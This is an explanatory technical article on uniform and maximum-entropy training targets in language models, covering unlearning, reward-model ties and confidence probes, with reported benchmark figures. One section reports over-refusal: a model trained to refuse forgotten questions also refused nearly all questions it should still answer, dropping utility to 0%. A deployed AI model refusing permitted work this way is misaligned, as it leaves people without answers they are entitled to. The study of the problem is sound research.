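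The detector scored a passage by the average number of bits needed to encode each token, which is high when the model predicts the passage badly. If the model predicts uniformly over 10,000 words, encoding any next word takes 13.3 bits, so the training should give unfamiliar text a high score. The OOD passages were also in English, but came from emails, weblogs, product reviews and similar sources.

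The word model's FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 0.98%. The character model's fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, and stayed at 100% on weblogs. Its overall AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%. One likely reason for the difference is that newspapers and encyclopedias spell words the same way. In both, "e" often follows "th", so the two terms of the loss conflict.

There appears to be no comparable test on a large language model. Designing one would be hard because such a model has already trained on emails, weblogs and encyclopedias, so few kinds of ordinary text are outside its training data.

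### Why equal token probabilities suit generation badly

A language model asked "Where was Mozart born?" might begin its answer with "Mozart" (50%), "In" (30%) or "Salzburg" (20%), and name Salzburg in every case. Its most likely first token then has a probability of only 50%, although the probability that it answers Salzburg is 100%.

A model asked where Clara Venn, an invented novelist, was born might begin "She was born in" with almost 100% confidence in each word, then spread its probability equally over fifty cities. Its average confidence over the five tokens would be about 80%, although its confidence in any one city would be 2%. Token probabilities therefore mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording.

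A uniform target on every token would randomize the wording of a response as well as its answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would get a probability of about 0.0008%, and sampling from that distribution produces gibberish. Applying the uniform target only to the last token would not help much. If 1,000 tokens can begin the name of a city, they would get less than 1% of the probability in total, so a sentence that should end with a city would almost always end in nonsense.

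The sensible target for the last token is equal probability over plausible cities, but this requires a list of those cities. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the options are already given. A model that must answer A, B, C or D is a classifier with four classes, so the uniform target is 25% for each letter.

### Forgetting by maximum entropy

Gibberish output can be acceptable in unlearning, which means removing specific content from a trained model, such as facts about a person who has asked for them to be deleted, without retraining it from scratch. Engineers fine-tune the model on a "forget set" of that content and usually also on a "retain set" of similar material that it should retain.

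The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the ordinary loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, and *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) states that maximising it often makes the model collapse. Gradient ascent also doesn't specify where the probability taken from the original token should go. According to *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), it may move to a close synonym.

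Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used a uniform target instead. Let p_t be the model's prediction for token t of a text of T tokens from the forget set, U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and α a penalty weight. They minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,U)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\bigl[-\log p(y|x)\bigr]$$

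where y is the answer to a retained question x. This is the outlier exposure loss with the forget set as the outlier set, except that the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction. It equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the prediction, so minimising it maximises entropy.

Reversing the direction limits the loss to at most 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, whereas the original outlier term can grow without limit. But like CEDA's penalty on noise images, the reversed loss has a weak gradient on confident predictions. With ten classes and a confidence of 99.9%, its derivative for the top class is about a hundredth of the original term's.

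Yuan and colleagues tested this by making the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget 20 real people. In the table, "utility" combines six measures of the model's answers about 20 other people who were not in the fine-tuning data. "Forgetting" is higher when its answers about the forgotten people are less similar to the original answers. The last column averages scores on five general tests, including trivia.

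| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Trivia | Five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61% | 30% | 51% | 57% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 90% | 7% | 37% |
| Maximum entropy | 49% | 93% | 49% | 53% |
| Trained to refuse | 0% | 82% | 25% | 49% |
| Trained to refuse, with answer preservation | 53% | 82% | 34% | 50% |

Maximum entropy removed the most and did far less damage than gradient ascent, but it still flattened legitimate predictions. The average token probability in correct answers about other people fell from 34% to 21%. The share of the model's answers that entailed the correct one fell from 63% to 49%.

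The uniform target may not be the main cause of the drop in utility. Yuan and colleagues also ran the experiment with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone lowered utility from 61% to 48%. Adding the maximum-entropy loss lowered it by only two more points, to 46%. They report no such control for full fine-tuning.

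The outputs on forgotten material were gibberish, as expected. In a test with invented authors, the model gave the original answer word for word after one pass through the data, but produced scraps of several languages and alphabets after two. Another sample repeated a single Cyrillic letter hundreds of times. A decoder that always picks the most probable token could produce this, because it would keep choosing the same token even if it were only slightly more probable than the others.

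Yuan and colleagues consider nonsense safer than hallucinated answers, because people might believe a hallucination but nobody would believe a row of Cyrillic letters. A model never trained on the invented authors in the forget set still answered questions about them, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to be hallucinations.

### Flattening fewer tokens, and flattening them less

More recent methods try to remove the answer while keeping the wording around it. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines success as making the original token improbable at factual positions, such as a name, while the loss at positions that carry only grammar rises by no more than a set tolerance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) maximises entropy only at tokens that carry the knowledge to be removed. In the Clara Venn example, it would flatten the prediction for the city's name and leave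 the predictions for "She was born in" alone.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* also selects tokens, and at each one evens out only the logits of the leading candidates rather than those of the whole vocabulary. This takes less computation. It also keeps the flattened prediction closer to a choice among plausible words, if the leading candidates were already plausible.

There is some disagreement about when the flattening should stop. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* uses a loss computed from the largest and the average logit, and counts it as an advantage that the gradient stays above zero even when predictions are nearly uniform. *BLADE* (2026) treats such gradients as harmful, because they keep disturbing features that the retained knowledge also uses. Its loss for each token is

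$$\max\bigl(0,\;\tau\log V - H(p_t)\bigr)$$

where V is the vocabulary size, H the entropy and τ a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches the chosen fraction of its maximum, the token no longer contributes. With τ = 0.5 and 128,000 tokens, training stops when the prediction is as uncertain as an equal choice among about 358 tokens. The argument for stopping seems stronger when the model has to remain useful, since 358 equally likely names already hide the original one.

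### Refusals and over-refusal

Training a model to give a refusal such as "I don't know" avoids gibberish. The refusal resembles a reject class more than a uniform target, because the model learns a definite response to the unwanted inputs. Yuan and colleagues replaced each answer in the forget set with a refusal chosen at random from a list of 100, then trained on the result with the ordinary loss.

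The model also refused questions that it should still have answered. On questions about other people, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 78% to 0.15%, and none of the model's answers implied the correct one. This is why the table shows 0% utility.

Over-refusal, the counterpart of flattening, affects the model's predictions differently. Yuan and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answers directly and found an average of 36% per token, slightly higher than before training. The model could still continue a correct answer once it had begun, but it began with a refusal instead. Measuring only the probability of correct answers would therefore not reveal the problem at all.

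Their remedy, answer preservation, replaces the ordinary loss on the retain set with

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(\text{refusal}\,|\,x)}{p(\text{answer}\,|\,x)}\right)$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. The loss lowers the probability of refusing a retained question and raises that of the original answer. Its gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the probability of the answer divided by that of the refusal. With β = 1, this weight is 0.1 when the answer is nine times as probable as the refusal, and 0.5 when the two are equal, so the correction grows as refusals spread.

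Answer preservation restored utility to 53%, but the trivia score recovered only to 34%, compared with 51% before unlearning. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the trivia score fell because the short questions and answers resemble the forget set. With LoRA, plain refusal training left the trivia score at 46% but still reduced utility on questions about similar people to zero. Over-refusal, like flattening, was worst on inputs close to those the model had learned to reject.

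These figures come from training a model to refuse questions it could answer. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer would use questions it gets wrong, and the rate of over-refusal could then be quite different.

### Ties in reward models

A reward model estimates which of two answers to a prompt people would prefer, so it has only two classes. Developers use reward models to train language models, but reward models often learn superficial cues. If 80% of the preferred answers in the training data are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by comparing lengths.

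Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, counter this by borrowing answers from other prompts. Each training prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and they add four answers written for two other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt. The label is a tie, so the target is 50% for each.

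Suppose the prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the borrowed answers are a long list of tax rules and a short note on tyres. If the model prefers the tax rules with 80% probability, the loss is 0.92, compared with a minimum of 0.69, and training reduces the difference between the two scores. The model can only base a preference here on length and formatting, so the target of equal preference trains it to ignore them.

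Like the uniform target, a tie constrains only the difference between the scores, not their overall level. The six ties therefore do not train the model to give irrelevant answers low scores, but the other eight pairs do.

Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Of the new pairs, they kept only those on which this model's prediction was off by at least 0.2, a step that resembles outlier mining. They then trained a second model on the original data plus these pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult conversations but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that superficial cues matter less in mathematics and code.

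Most of the improvement came from the borrowed answers rather than the ties. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model, then compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 51.7% with the borrowed answers but no ties, and 52.5% with both. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, adding the ties lowered the score from 8.44 to 8.31.

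Borrowed answers can also be mislabelled. The rules treat them as irrelevant, but a refusal written for one dangerous request may be the best response to another. Familiar images contaminate an outlier set in the same way. Accuracy on safety questions still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so the mislabelling probably had little effect.

Ties seem to have helped more in a successor called Crome, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model rewrite answers to make one quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse. They then moved original and rewritten pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. The better answer to the original question may also be longer or clearer, so the tie trains the reward model not to reward those features when neither answer is relevant.

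With the same 9-billion-parameter base model, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2% for an ordinary reward model, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. Crome's gains come from its whole method, including the rewritten answers. In a separate comparison, every version of Crome with some form of tie did better than the version without ties. With a different base model, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Crome's advantage over RRM was only 1.1 points, and its accuracy on difficult conversations was 3.1 points lower than RRM's.

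Neither paper tested a reward model with more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much ties would help far larger ones.

### Inducing uncertainty without a target

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) addresses a problem with measuring a language model's confidence. One way to measure it is to train a probe, a single linear layer that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is correct. The probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers. If the model answers nearly every available question correctly, the probe learns to predict success every time and is overconfident on hard questions.

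They solve this by damaging a copy of the model. They either raise the copy's loss on easy science questions by gradient ascent or randomly switch off parts of its attention layers (dropout). They then train the probe on the damaged copy and attach it to the original. The method uses no uniform target, and the original model's answers and accuracy do not change.

The table gives the calibration error of probes that read the model's state after it has answered. The first two tests contain hard science questions. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and all three models answered at least 93% of them correctly.

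| Test | Model | Ordinary probe | Gradient ascent | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| GPQA | Phi-4, 14 billion | 40% | 29% | 24% |
| GPQA | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 61% | 32% | 53% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4, 14 billion | 26% | 14% | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41% | 18% | 27% |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5% | 7% | 20% |
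| ARC-Easy | Phi-4, 14 billion | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3% | 10% | 1% |

On hard questions, both methods improved calibration in every row of the table, but they did not make the probes better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Across 12 comparisons on these questions, including some with probes that read the state before the answer, AUROC, which measures this ranking, fell in six with dropout and in eight with gradient ascent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from lower confidence overall, as with temperature scaling.

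The drawback is underconfidence on easy questions. Phi-4 answered 98% of ARC-Easy correctly, so nearly all of the dropout probe's 18-point error must come from assigning too little confidence to correct answers. This flattening is in the probe rather than the model. Gradient ascent mostly avoided the problem, and Hager and colleagues suggest that method for models that will seldom face hard questions.

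The kind of uncertainty also mattered. Probes trained to recognise ambiguous questions instead gave less reliable results, and some ranked answers worse than chance. The model evidently represents ambiguous questions differently from questions it cannot answer.

Hager and colleagues present the experiment as a simulation of what leading models will face as they outgrow the available tests. The largest of their three models had 14 billion parameters. They did not try damaging the copy with a maximum-entropy loss.
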